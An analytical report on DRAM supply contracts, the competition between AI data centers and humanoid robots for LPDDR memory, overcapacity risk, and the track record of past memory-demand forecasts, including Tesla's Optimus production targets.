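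Some contracts in the industry may have no fixed minimum price. According to *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026), the parties renegotiate prices every year or half-year, with either a minimum price or a limit on how far the price can move. A limit protects the seller less than a minimum does. If a contract allowed a 15% drop every six months, the price could almost halve in two years.

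Customers also pay deposits. *SK하이닉스 “빅테크 메모리 수요 견조”…10개사와 LTA 계약* (이, 2026) describes these as a way to keep the contracts in force even in a downturn. But if a customer has put down 20% of a contract's value and has nothing else to lose, it saves money by walking away once the market price falls more than 20% below the contract price.

Micron's contracts are stricter. Its 16 Strategic Customer Agreements, announced in June, are mostly "take-or-pay" contracts for 2026 to 2030, so customers have to pay for the agreed amount even if they don't want the memory. Fortune (2026) reports that the agreements have a floor and a ceiling price. Micron's managers put the minimum legally enforceable revenue at $100 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Customers backed their commitments with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay.

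Spread over five years, the guaranteed minimum of $100 billion is $20 billion a year. Micron's data-center business alone had more revenue than that in the June quarter, at over $25 billion. The guarantee would soften a slump, but revenue could still fall a long way before reaching the minimum.

Samsung plans to put 60–70% of its DRAM and NAND capacity under long-term contracts. It extends the contracts by one year annually, so about five years always remain.

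| Company | Agreements | Share of capacity | Customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (October) | 14 | over 50% in 2027 and 2028 | include large cloud companies | 杨 |
| Samsung (July) | 5 signed, 5 nearly complete | 60–70% planned | data-center operators and AI companies | 박 |
| Micron (June) | 16 | not given | 4 large cloud companies, other technology firms, automotive suppliers | Fortune |

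On its October call, SK Hynix described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029. According to the transcript 董 published, this included orders the company was still negotiating. Signed contracts cover only a little over half of the capacity in 2027 and 2028, so "sold out" is a well-informed prediction for the rest.

If the prediction is right, robots can't add much to the amount of DRAM SK Hynix sells before 2030, because the company would have to sell less to other customers to supply a large new one. Demand from robots could still raise prices and change who gets the memory.

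### Is any robot maker among the customers?

*Micron locks in automotive supply agreements as vehicle tech grows smarter* (Hsiao, 2026) lists seven automotive customers named by Micron: Qualcomm, Visteon, Harman, Joynext, Denso, Astemo and Hyundai Mobis. None of them is mainly a robot maker. *Micron SCA covers 7 auto customers, boosts supply chain* (Han, 2026) also reports seven among the 16 agreements, while Fortune reports nine and 박 mentions General Motors. The automotive agreements bind carmakers' suppliers to buy memory for years ahead, which supports Mehrotra's view that vehicles will come before robots.

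However, the contracts are weaker evidence of memory demand from self-driving. Visteon, Harman and Joynext are best known for dashboards and entertainment systems, so a good part of this memory may go into those systems.

Less is known about the other two companies' customers. SK Hynix has not listed its 14. According to 박, people in the industry guess that Samsung has signed contracts with Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, and is still negotiating with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom.

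Some companies on these lists could be buying memory for robots. AgiBot and Unitree use Nvidia's Jetson computers, which come with memory on board, so Nvidia has to obtain the DRAM. A supply agreement with Nvidia could therefore cover thousands of robots without naming a robot maker. Hyundai Mobis belongs to the same group as Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, and Qualcomm sells processors for robots as well as cars. The absence of robot makers from the lists is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, though it does suggest that their own orders are still small.

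Some robot companies are asking for contracts of their own, according to the unnamed industry source 박 quoted in November. The terms could be hard to meet. A company that expects to build 100,000 robots a year with 32 GB each needs 3.2 million GB a year, worth about $48 million at the third quarter's average price, or $240 million over five years. If it had to provide guarantees in the same proportion as Micron's customers, it would need about $53 million up front. Under take-or-pay terms, it would also owe the rest of the contract's value if the robots didn't sell. Unlike a cloud company, which can use spare memory in its next server, a robot start-up with too few buyers has little use for it.

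### Why data centers now buy the same memory as robots

Until recently, makers of phones and other battery-powered devices bought most LPDDR, and servers used DDR5. Data-center operators are now adopting LPDDR because it uses less power and gives off less heat. A data center has a limited supply of electricity, so power saved on memory can run other equipment.

Phone makers usually solder LPDDR in place, but soldered memory is inconvenient in a server that has to run for years and may need repairs. Chipmakers therefore put LPDDR for servers on a small removable module called a SOCAMM. SK Hynix is mass-producing a 192 GB version for Nvidia's Vera Rubin servers, and Samsung has developed a module called SOCAMM2, 박 reports. SK Hynix also plans to sell more of these modules, according to its October release.

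Each Vera Rubin CPU socket has roughly 1,500 GB of memory, in eight 192 GB modules. That is as much DRAM as about 80 humanoids have, at Counterpoint's average of 19 GB each. A full Vera Rubin rack has 36 of these CPUs, so it uses as much LPDDR as nearly 3,000 humanoids, and large data centers have hundreds or thousands of racks.

A memory maker can package similar LPDDR chips for a phone, a robot or a server module, so it has to decide who gets them. 박 explains that chipmakers favor server products for their higher profits, so robot makers have trouble getting enough memory in time for mass production.

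Profit margins alone don't explain this preference. Micron's highest margin in its latest quarter was on memory for phones and PCs, although it shipped less of it. SK Hynix expects higher HBM4 prices to narrow the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM, which implies that ordinary DRAM is currently more profitable. If chipmakers considered only this quarter's margins, they would probably move some capacity back to phones.

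Large, predictable orders are a better explanation. Cloud companies commit to buy for five years and pay deposits, while most robot makers can't say how many robots they will build next year. Scarcity then raises margins in the rest of the market.

Contracts also expose other buyers to production shortfalls. Suppose a chipmaker has promised 60% of its planned output to contract customers and then makes 10% less than planned. If it delivers every contracted chip, the remaining buyers, including any robot maker without a contract, share 30% of planned output instead of 40%, a cut of a quarter.

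Even some data-center customers have moved from 12-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones. SK Hynix's managers said this lets the customers build more AI processors from a limited supply. Tesla made a similar choice with Optimus.

### What the new factories are for

SK Hynix told analysts that it would invest considerably more in 2027 than in 2026, but didn't give an amount. The money will go to equipment for making finer circuits, a new factory in Yongin, south of Seoul, and other construction in South Korea and abroad. The company had already raised its spending plans in July, according to S&P Global (2026).

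In October 2025 TrendForce cited a Korean report that SK Hynix kept capital spending at around 35% of sales, averaged over three years. Applied to the third quarter's sales alone, that share would be about 37 trillion won ($28 billion). If the company keeps to this rule, actual spending would be well below that at first, because the average still includes much weaker years. Spending would also stay high for a while after sales began to fall, when new capacity would be least needed.

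Two sites will add most of SK Hynix's new DRAM output in the near term. The M15X factory, which the company is using to make more HBM4, should reach full capacity by the end of 2026. The first phase of Yongin is due to open in 2027. Evertiq describes this as "full-scale operation", but managers spoke on the call of increasing production gradually. SK Hynix also plans to open clean rooms in stages, so most of Yongin's output will probably arrive in 2028 or later. Counterpoint gives a similar date for the industry's main new factories.

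The release doesn't connect any of this spending to robots. The DRAM products it promotes are HBM4, DDR5 and SOCAMM modules for AI servers, and its NAND section focuses on data-center drives. But a plant that makes LPDDR for servers could also make it for robots, so Yongin could supply them later even if SK Hynix is building it for data centers.

### Could the new factories produce too much?

SK Hynix's managers argue that more factories need not lead to a glut. In July they said that the company was expanding on the basis of confirmed demand and that this limited the risk (박 and 권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"*). In October they added that HBM and finer circuits hold back output. Micron made a similar case in June, adding that more wafer capacity requires entirely new sites.

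HBM needs about three times as much silicon per gigabyte as conventional DRAM. If a company increased its wafer capacity by 20% and used all the added capacity for HBM, its output in gigabytes would rise by less than 7%.

The same ratio becomes a danger if demand for HBM falls. If the company then switched those wafers to ordinary DRAM, the new capacity would produce three times as many gigabytes. The switch would take time and leave some chip-stacking equipment idle, but the extra memory would reach the market just as the AI boom weakened.

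Output can also grow faster than the managers' argument suggests. SK Hynix expects to ship around 25% more DRAM, measured in bits, in the fourth quarter than in the third, though one quarter can be misleading, especially while M15X is filling up. Micron says its next DRAM process, due to enter production in the second half of 2027, will fit over 20% more bits in the same area, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Új technológiai ütemtervet mutatott be a Micron* (2026). Finer circuits may help less than they used to, but a 20% gain still matters when SK Hynix expects demand to grow by about 25% a year.

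The contracts are the best reason to expect a milder downturn than past ones. Bank of America analysts quoted by 박 think such agreements will make memory prices permanently less volatile. A chipmaker that knows what customers must buy in 2028 can delay buying equipment it won't need, and SK Hynix has said it will adjust the size and timing of its investment. It is also returning about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, nearly as much as its third-quarter revenue, so not all its spare cash is going into factories.

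But most of the large customers are in the same business. If spending on AI data centers fell sharply, many would want to buy less at once, and a supplier that depends on them for future orders might renegotiate rather than sue. The contracts also cover only part of each company's output. With 60% under contract, a 10% fall in total demand would mean a 25% fall in demand for the uncontracted output if contract customers took everything they had promised to buy. Prices for that output could drop steeply, and contract prices that follow the market would drop too, until they reached their floors.

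Investors have had doubts as well. Micron's shares fell 29% in July, weeks after it announced its agreements, according to *Micron is spending $10bn on a memory research lab* (Dina, 2026). Hsiao (2026) writes in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* that the industry's boom-and-bust pattern is giving way to a contracted business "for now". That qualification seems right, because the five-year contracts have existed only during a shortage, and nobody has yet seen what customers do with them when memory is cheap.

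### Memory designed for robots

On 8 June 2026, SK Hynix and Nvidia announced a multi-year agreement to jointly develop memory. 권 reports that it covers Nvidia's robot computer, Jetson Thor, as well as Vera Rubin, the Vera CPU and the RTX Spark PC platform. *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement* (Shilov, 2026) also describes it as a supply agreement, which could help Nvidia's robot customers if the terms reserve memory for Thor.

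Robots are a small part of that deal. The companies presented it as a partnership on memory for "AI factories", meaning large data centers, according to IANS's *Nvidia, SK hynix sign multi-year deal for AI factories* (2026). The reports give no specification, quantity or sales date for new memory for Thor. Tech Times' *Nvidia and SK Group Sign First Multi-Platform AI Alliance* (2026) reports that SK Hynix will bring HBM4 to all four platforms, but this is probably wrong for Thor, whose current version uses LPDDR5X.

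At a trade fair in Seoul in October, Micron vice president Lee Cheol said the company was developing "edge inference memory" (EIM) for physical AI, according to 东方财富网's *美光科技：正在为物理AI研发EIM存储器* (2026). "Edge" devices run AI themselves instead of relying on a data center. Micron had not yet disclosed the design. Cedar News' *Micron Developing EIM Memory for Humanoid Robots* (2026), a repost from a Korean trade publication, explains that LPDDR alone is becoming too slow for larger robot models, while HBM isn't power-efficient enough for battery-powered robots.

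About a week later, Micron presented a roadmap that included *vertical* edge inference memory, or vEIM. Tom's Hardware's *Micron plans to use wafer bonding and High-NA EUV for next-gen DRAM* reports that this memory would sit directly on top of the processor. Stacking shortens the distance data has to travel and leaves room for many more connections, so the memory can be faster and use less energy per bit. It also traps heat, because the processor's heat has to pass through or around the memory. HardverFokusz.hu mentions special structures to carry the heat away and a bandwidth target of 2 TB per second. vEIM is probably a form of the memory Lee described.

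At 2 TB per second, a processor could read 200 GB of memory ten times a second. Memory this fast would remove the main technical objection to Micron's 200 GB forecast, if enough of it fits on a processor. If only 16 or 32 GB fits, designers might use it for the model that controls movement and keep slower LPDDR for everything else. A robot could then become much more capable with far less than 200 GB.

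Micron plans to build vEIM on the DRAM process that starts production in the second half of 2027. Robots with this memory are therefore unlikely before 2028 and will probably come later, because a robot's processor has to be designed for memory that sits on top of it.

Samsung's plans are the vaguest. On its 30 July earnings call, it said it was developing chips for robots that would combine low-power memory, image sensors and contract chip manufacturing, according to 권. That month it also set up an office to speed up work on its own humanoid robots. If the robots succeed, Samsung could become one of its own memory customers, and it would be less likely than a start-up to run short of memory.

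The robot market is still too small to pay for much of this work. At the third quarter's average price, the DRAM in all the humanoids Counterpoint expects for 2026 is worth about $16 million, and the amount it forecasts for 2030 would be worth about $320 million. Micron alone is investing $10 billion over ten years in a research laboratory in Boise, Idaho, though it presumably also hopes to sell edge memory for cars, PCs and other devices. In July, Nvidia and SK Hynix's parent, SK Group, valued their wider partnership on data centers and memory at more than $500 billion, though Chen (2026), in *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM*, notes that they had signed letters of intent.

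Chipmakers are developing products for robots while devoting their money and factory capacity to data centers. This is compatible with SK Hynix's forecast, because a company that expects large robot orders in the 2030s has no reason to reserve factory space for them in 2026. But developing a product costs far less than building a factory, so a chipmaker might develop one for robots even if it thought the robot market had only a modest chance of becoming large.

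## How earlier forecasts of this kind turned out

At an investor day in May 2018, Micron's managers forecast how much memory self-driving cars and AI servers would need, and told investors that the memory industry had become more stable. AI servers have since needed more memory than forecast, but self-driving cars are years late, and the industry had gone through two downturns by the end of 2023.

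### Self-driving cars

The slides from Micron's *2018 Analyst & Investor Event* (2018) give 8 GB of DRAM for a 2017 car with basic driver assistance, 16 GB for a Level 3 car in 2021 and 74 GB for a Level 5 car in 2025. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but needs a driver ready to take over, while a Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere. Micron expected storage to grow even faster, from 8 GB of NAND to 256 GB and then 1 TB. It also forecast 26 million vehicles at Level 3 or above by 2025. In *How Big Is the Autonomous Vehicle Opportunity for Micron?*, Tayal (2018) took this to mean vehicles on the road.

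Nobody sells a Level 5 car in 2026, and the forecast of 26 million was almost certainly far too high. Robotaxi fleets number in the thousands, and most other cars with advanced systems still need a driver to supervise. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026) reports that Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised driving software at the end of September. Tesla's robotaxis had driven a total of nearly 3.2 million kilometres without a driver, about as far as 160 private cars go in a year at 20,000 km each.

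Memory in cars grew even without the expected progress in self-driving. PC Gamer reports that the average car's driver assistance is below Level 2, but by Mehrotra's figure the average car has 16 GB of DRAM, as much as Micron once expected in a Level 3 car. Some expensive cars have passed the Level 5 figure. TrendForce's *How Much Memory Does a Modern Vehicle Need?* cites estimates of at least 40 GB in a digitally advanced car and possibly over 100 GB in a high-end one, with storage of up to 1.5 TB in a Mercedes-Benz. Much of the DRAM has little to do with driving. Mercedes uses 24 GB for its dashboard and entertainment system, and an AI assistant that runs in the car needs another 4–12 GB.

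Micron's forecasts improved as 2025 came closer. In a later white paper, Micron predicted that the average car would have 16 GB of DRAM that year. This matches Mehrotra's figure, though both numbers come from Micron. Micron described 16 GB as three times the 2021 level, so the average car had about 5 GB in 2021. It also put the 2021 market for memory in cars at $4 billion, a third less than the $5.9 billion it had forecast in 2018.

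The storage forecast is harder to check. The white paper predicts 204 GB of NAND per car in 2025, or 220 GB including DRAM. An undated page on Micron's website gives about 90 GB for NAND and DRAM combined, for the same year and number of cars (97 million).

Micron's estimate of how much memory self-driving cars would need grew while the cars were delayed. TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Expects Future Autonomous Cars to Require 300GB+ DRAM* (2026) gives the company's March 2026 figure for a Level 4 car as over 300 GB, four times what Micron had earlier expected for the more capable Level 5. The 200 GB figure for humanoids could be just as far off, in either direction.

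Another forecast from 2018 was much easier to meet. A speaker at Flash Memory Summit (2018), an industry conference, predicted that carmakers would produce 6.74 million vehicles at Levels 2 to 4 in 2020. Level 2 cars need constant supervision by the driver, so carmakers could have reached that total without making a single car that drives itself. SK Hynix's forecast combines vehicles and robots, so it could similarly be met by vehicles alone.

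### AI servers and phones

Micron expected the DRAM in a standard server to grow from 145 GB in 2017 to 366 GB in 2021, and an AI training server to have 2.5 TB by then. It also expected the data-center memory market to grow from $29 billion to $62 billion over the same period. In May 2023, in the middle of a slump, a Micron executive was still making this case. Chandrasekaran (2023) said in *Video Message Transcript* that AI servers needed up to eight times as much DRAM as standard ones.

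Demand then grew well beyond these figures. Micron's data-center revenue was over $25 billion in the June 2026 quarter. At that rate, Micron alone would take in $62 billion in less than eight months. High prices account for much of that, but quantities have also grown. Two CPU sockets in one of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks together have 3 TB of DRAM, more than the whole AI server in Micron's forecast, without counting the HBM on the GPUs.

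Micron was right about AI servers but did not foresee what would make them so important. Its slides presented computer vision as AI's next frontier, gave diagnosing pneumonia from medical images as the example, and listed HBM as a product still under development. The largest growth came after 2021, so an investor who acted on the forecast in 2018 went through two slumps first.

Micron's forecasts for established markets were good too. It expected the DRAM in the average phone to grow from 2.7 GB in 2017 to 4.8 GB in 2021. Another four years of growth at that rate would give 8.5 GB in 2025, and Counterpoint's figure for that December was 8.4 GB. For DRAM as a whole, Micron forecast growth of about 20% a year from 11.5 billion GB in 2017. Output is now roughly 50 billion GB a year, which implies average annual growth of nearly 18%.

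### Two downturns

Steady growth in volume did not bring steady profits. In September 2018 Micron reported record annual revenue of $30.4 billion and a gross margin of 71% on DRAM in its latest quarter. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2018 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2018), Mehrotra said he expected the industry's cycles to be "more dampened than in the past" and DRAM profits to stay strong in the next financial year. He argued that finer circuits were adding less output than before, that new supply needed more investment and that demand came from a wider range of customers. He also called Micron's shares undervalued.

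In October 2026, SK Hynix's managers made much the same argument about supply as the one made in 2018, and also said that their shares were undervalued. The argument may be better now, but two downturns followed the 2018 version.

Around March 2019, Fox Business' *How Micron Will Profit From Self-Driving Cars* reported that Micron's quarterly revenue had dropped nearly 21% and its earnings per share more than 39%, as memory prices fell. SK Hynix's profits fell much further. The annual figures below are company results reported by The Asia Business Daily's *'Earnings Shock' SK Hynix*, TechPowerUp and DIGITIMES.

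| Year | SK Hynix operating profit or loss | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20.84 trillion won | The Asia Business Daily |
| 2019 | 2.71 trillion won | TechPowerUp |
| 2022 | 7.01 trillion won | The Asia Business Daily |
| 2023 | −7.73 trillion won | DIGITIMES |

SK Hynix's profit fell 87% in 2019, which is hard to call dampened, though the company stayed profitable with an operating margin of 10%. The next slump was much worse. Sales fell 63%, from a record 13.8 trillion won in the second quarter of 2022 to 5.1 trillion won in the first quarter of 2023, when SK Hynix lost 3.4 trillion won, according to its results release on TechPowerUp.

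SK hynix had invested 19 trillion won in 2022, which suggests that it expected demand to last. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Turns to Loss for the First Time in 10 Years* reported that the company then planned to cut investment by more than half in 2023. Outside analysts did little better. The loss in the last quarter of 2022 was 41% larger than brokerages had forecast. The brokerages then predicted losses until the end of 2023, but SK hynix (2024) announced a profit of 346 billion won for that year's final quarter.

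TrendForce's *Strong Performance in HBM Ends SK Hynix’s Four Consecutive Quarters of Losses* (2024) attributes the company's return to profit to sales of HBM for AI servers. That recovery is the best precedent for the hope that demand from robots could end a future slump in memory. But AI demand ended the 2023 slump only after a year of heavy losses, and it came from companies that could already afford to order in bulk.

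### Would contracts have helped?

Memory makers had no five-year contracts on today's scale in those downturns. If half of SK Hynix's sales in mid-2022 had been under contracts that limited the fall in revenue from those sales to 30%, its total sales in the first quarter of 2023 would have been about 7.4 trillion won instead of 5.1 trillion. With the same costs, it would have lost about 1.1 trillion won instead of 3.4 trillion.

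This is probably too favorable, because the uncontracted half of sales would have fallen further than it did. SK Hynix's undisclosed price floors could also be much more than 30% below current prices.

Today's profit margins offer more protection against losses than the contracts do. With operating profit at 80% of revenue, SK Hynix's sales could fall by almost four-fifths before it lost money, if its costs stayed the same. Its costs will rise as new factories open, but a loss like that of 2023 is unlikely in the next year or two. Investors in a new factory have to worry instead about a steep fall in prices and profits, which is still quite possible.

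### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Robot production targets for a single year are easier to check. Early in 2025, Musk gave three such targets for Optimus (IndustryWeek, *Musk Retreats From Tesla’s 2025 Growth Forecast*; TechCentral.ie, *Tesla plans production of 5,000 Optimus robots*, 2025; Hetzner, *Tesla’s CEO Elon Musk returns to rally his troops*, 2025). Tesla has not published its Optimus output, so the last column of numbers is an estimate.

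| Date of statement | Target | Robots built | Source of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 in 2025, with "several thousand" more likely | Up to about 1,000 | IndustryWeek |
| March 2025 | 5,000 in 2025 | Up to about 1,000 | TechCentral.ie |
| March 2025 | 50,000 in 2026 | Perhaps 7,000–15,000 | Hetzner |

Tesla dropped its 2025 plan for Optimus that summer, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Optimus Plans Evaporated* (2025). Two people in the supply chain told Fast Company Middle East that Tesla had bought parts for 1,200 robots and built close to 1,000 before it stopped production. Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) found no evidence of even hundreds of robots. In January 2026 Musk said that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories weren't using it "in a material way". He had already warned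 that early production would be "agonizingly slow" (Fortune, 2026).

Tesla increased production from a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, and managers wanted more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). If Tesla stayed at 300 a week from August to December, it would build about 6,600 robots in those months. If production rose steadily from 300 to 1,000 a week, it would build about 14,000. Adding several hundred from earlier in the year gives the range in the table, 14–30% of the target.

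Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing, training and data collection, so they are weak evidence of customer demand. But a robot in a training center uses as much memory as one that Tesla sells.

By these numbers, Tesla is at least a year late. If it reaches 1,000 a week and stays there, it will build about 50,000 robots in 2027, the number Musk had hoped for in 2026. On the October 2026 earnings call, Musk said deliveries to other companies would begin around the end of 2027 and production of 20,000 a week was at least a year away (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*). Optimus has around 10,000 parts, and the part in shortest supply limits output. The hands are the hardest to make.

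Musk's near-term statements have also become less specific. Tesla's October update gave no production rate or target (EconoTimes, *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target*, 2026). In December Musk repeated his late 2027 date for production at scale, again without giving a number (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026).

Robot forecasts don't always turn out too high, as Morgan Stanley's January forecast for China showed. A company's target for its own new product differs from an analyst's estimate for a whole industry because the company also uses the target to motivate staff and attract investors.

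### Which parts tend to fail

These are only a few cases, and several come from one set of Micron slides. The forecasters were usually right that demand would grow. Their estimates of memory per device were accurate for phones and too low for self-driving cars, if Micron's current figure is right. They were least accurate about when a new product would arrive and how many people would buy it.

Micron's successful forecasts were about products that customers already bought in large numbers. Cloud companies had data centers and the money to expand them. Carmakers were selling tens of millions of cars a year, so they still added memory for screens and software when self-driving was late. Humanoid makers have no such fallback, because few customers will buy a robot that can't do useful work. SK Hynix's forecast for vehicles is therefore safer than its forecast for robots, at least if the vehicle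 forecast includes ordinary cars.

The timing is the weakest part of the robot forecast. If robots are delayed by a year or two, like Tesla's so far, some of the growth Micron expects starting in the late 2020s would still come during the shortage SK Hynix forecasts through 2030. Level 5 cars have missed their 2025 date and have no new one. A similar delay for robots would push most of their memory demand well into the 2030s.
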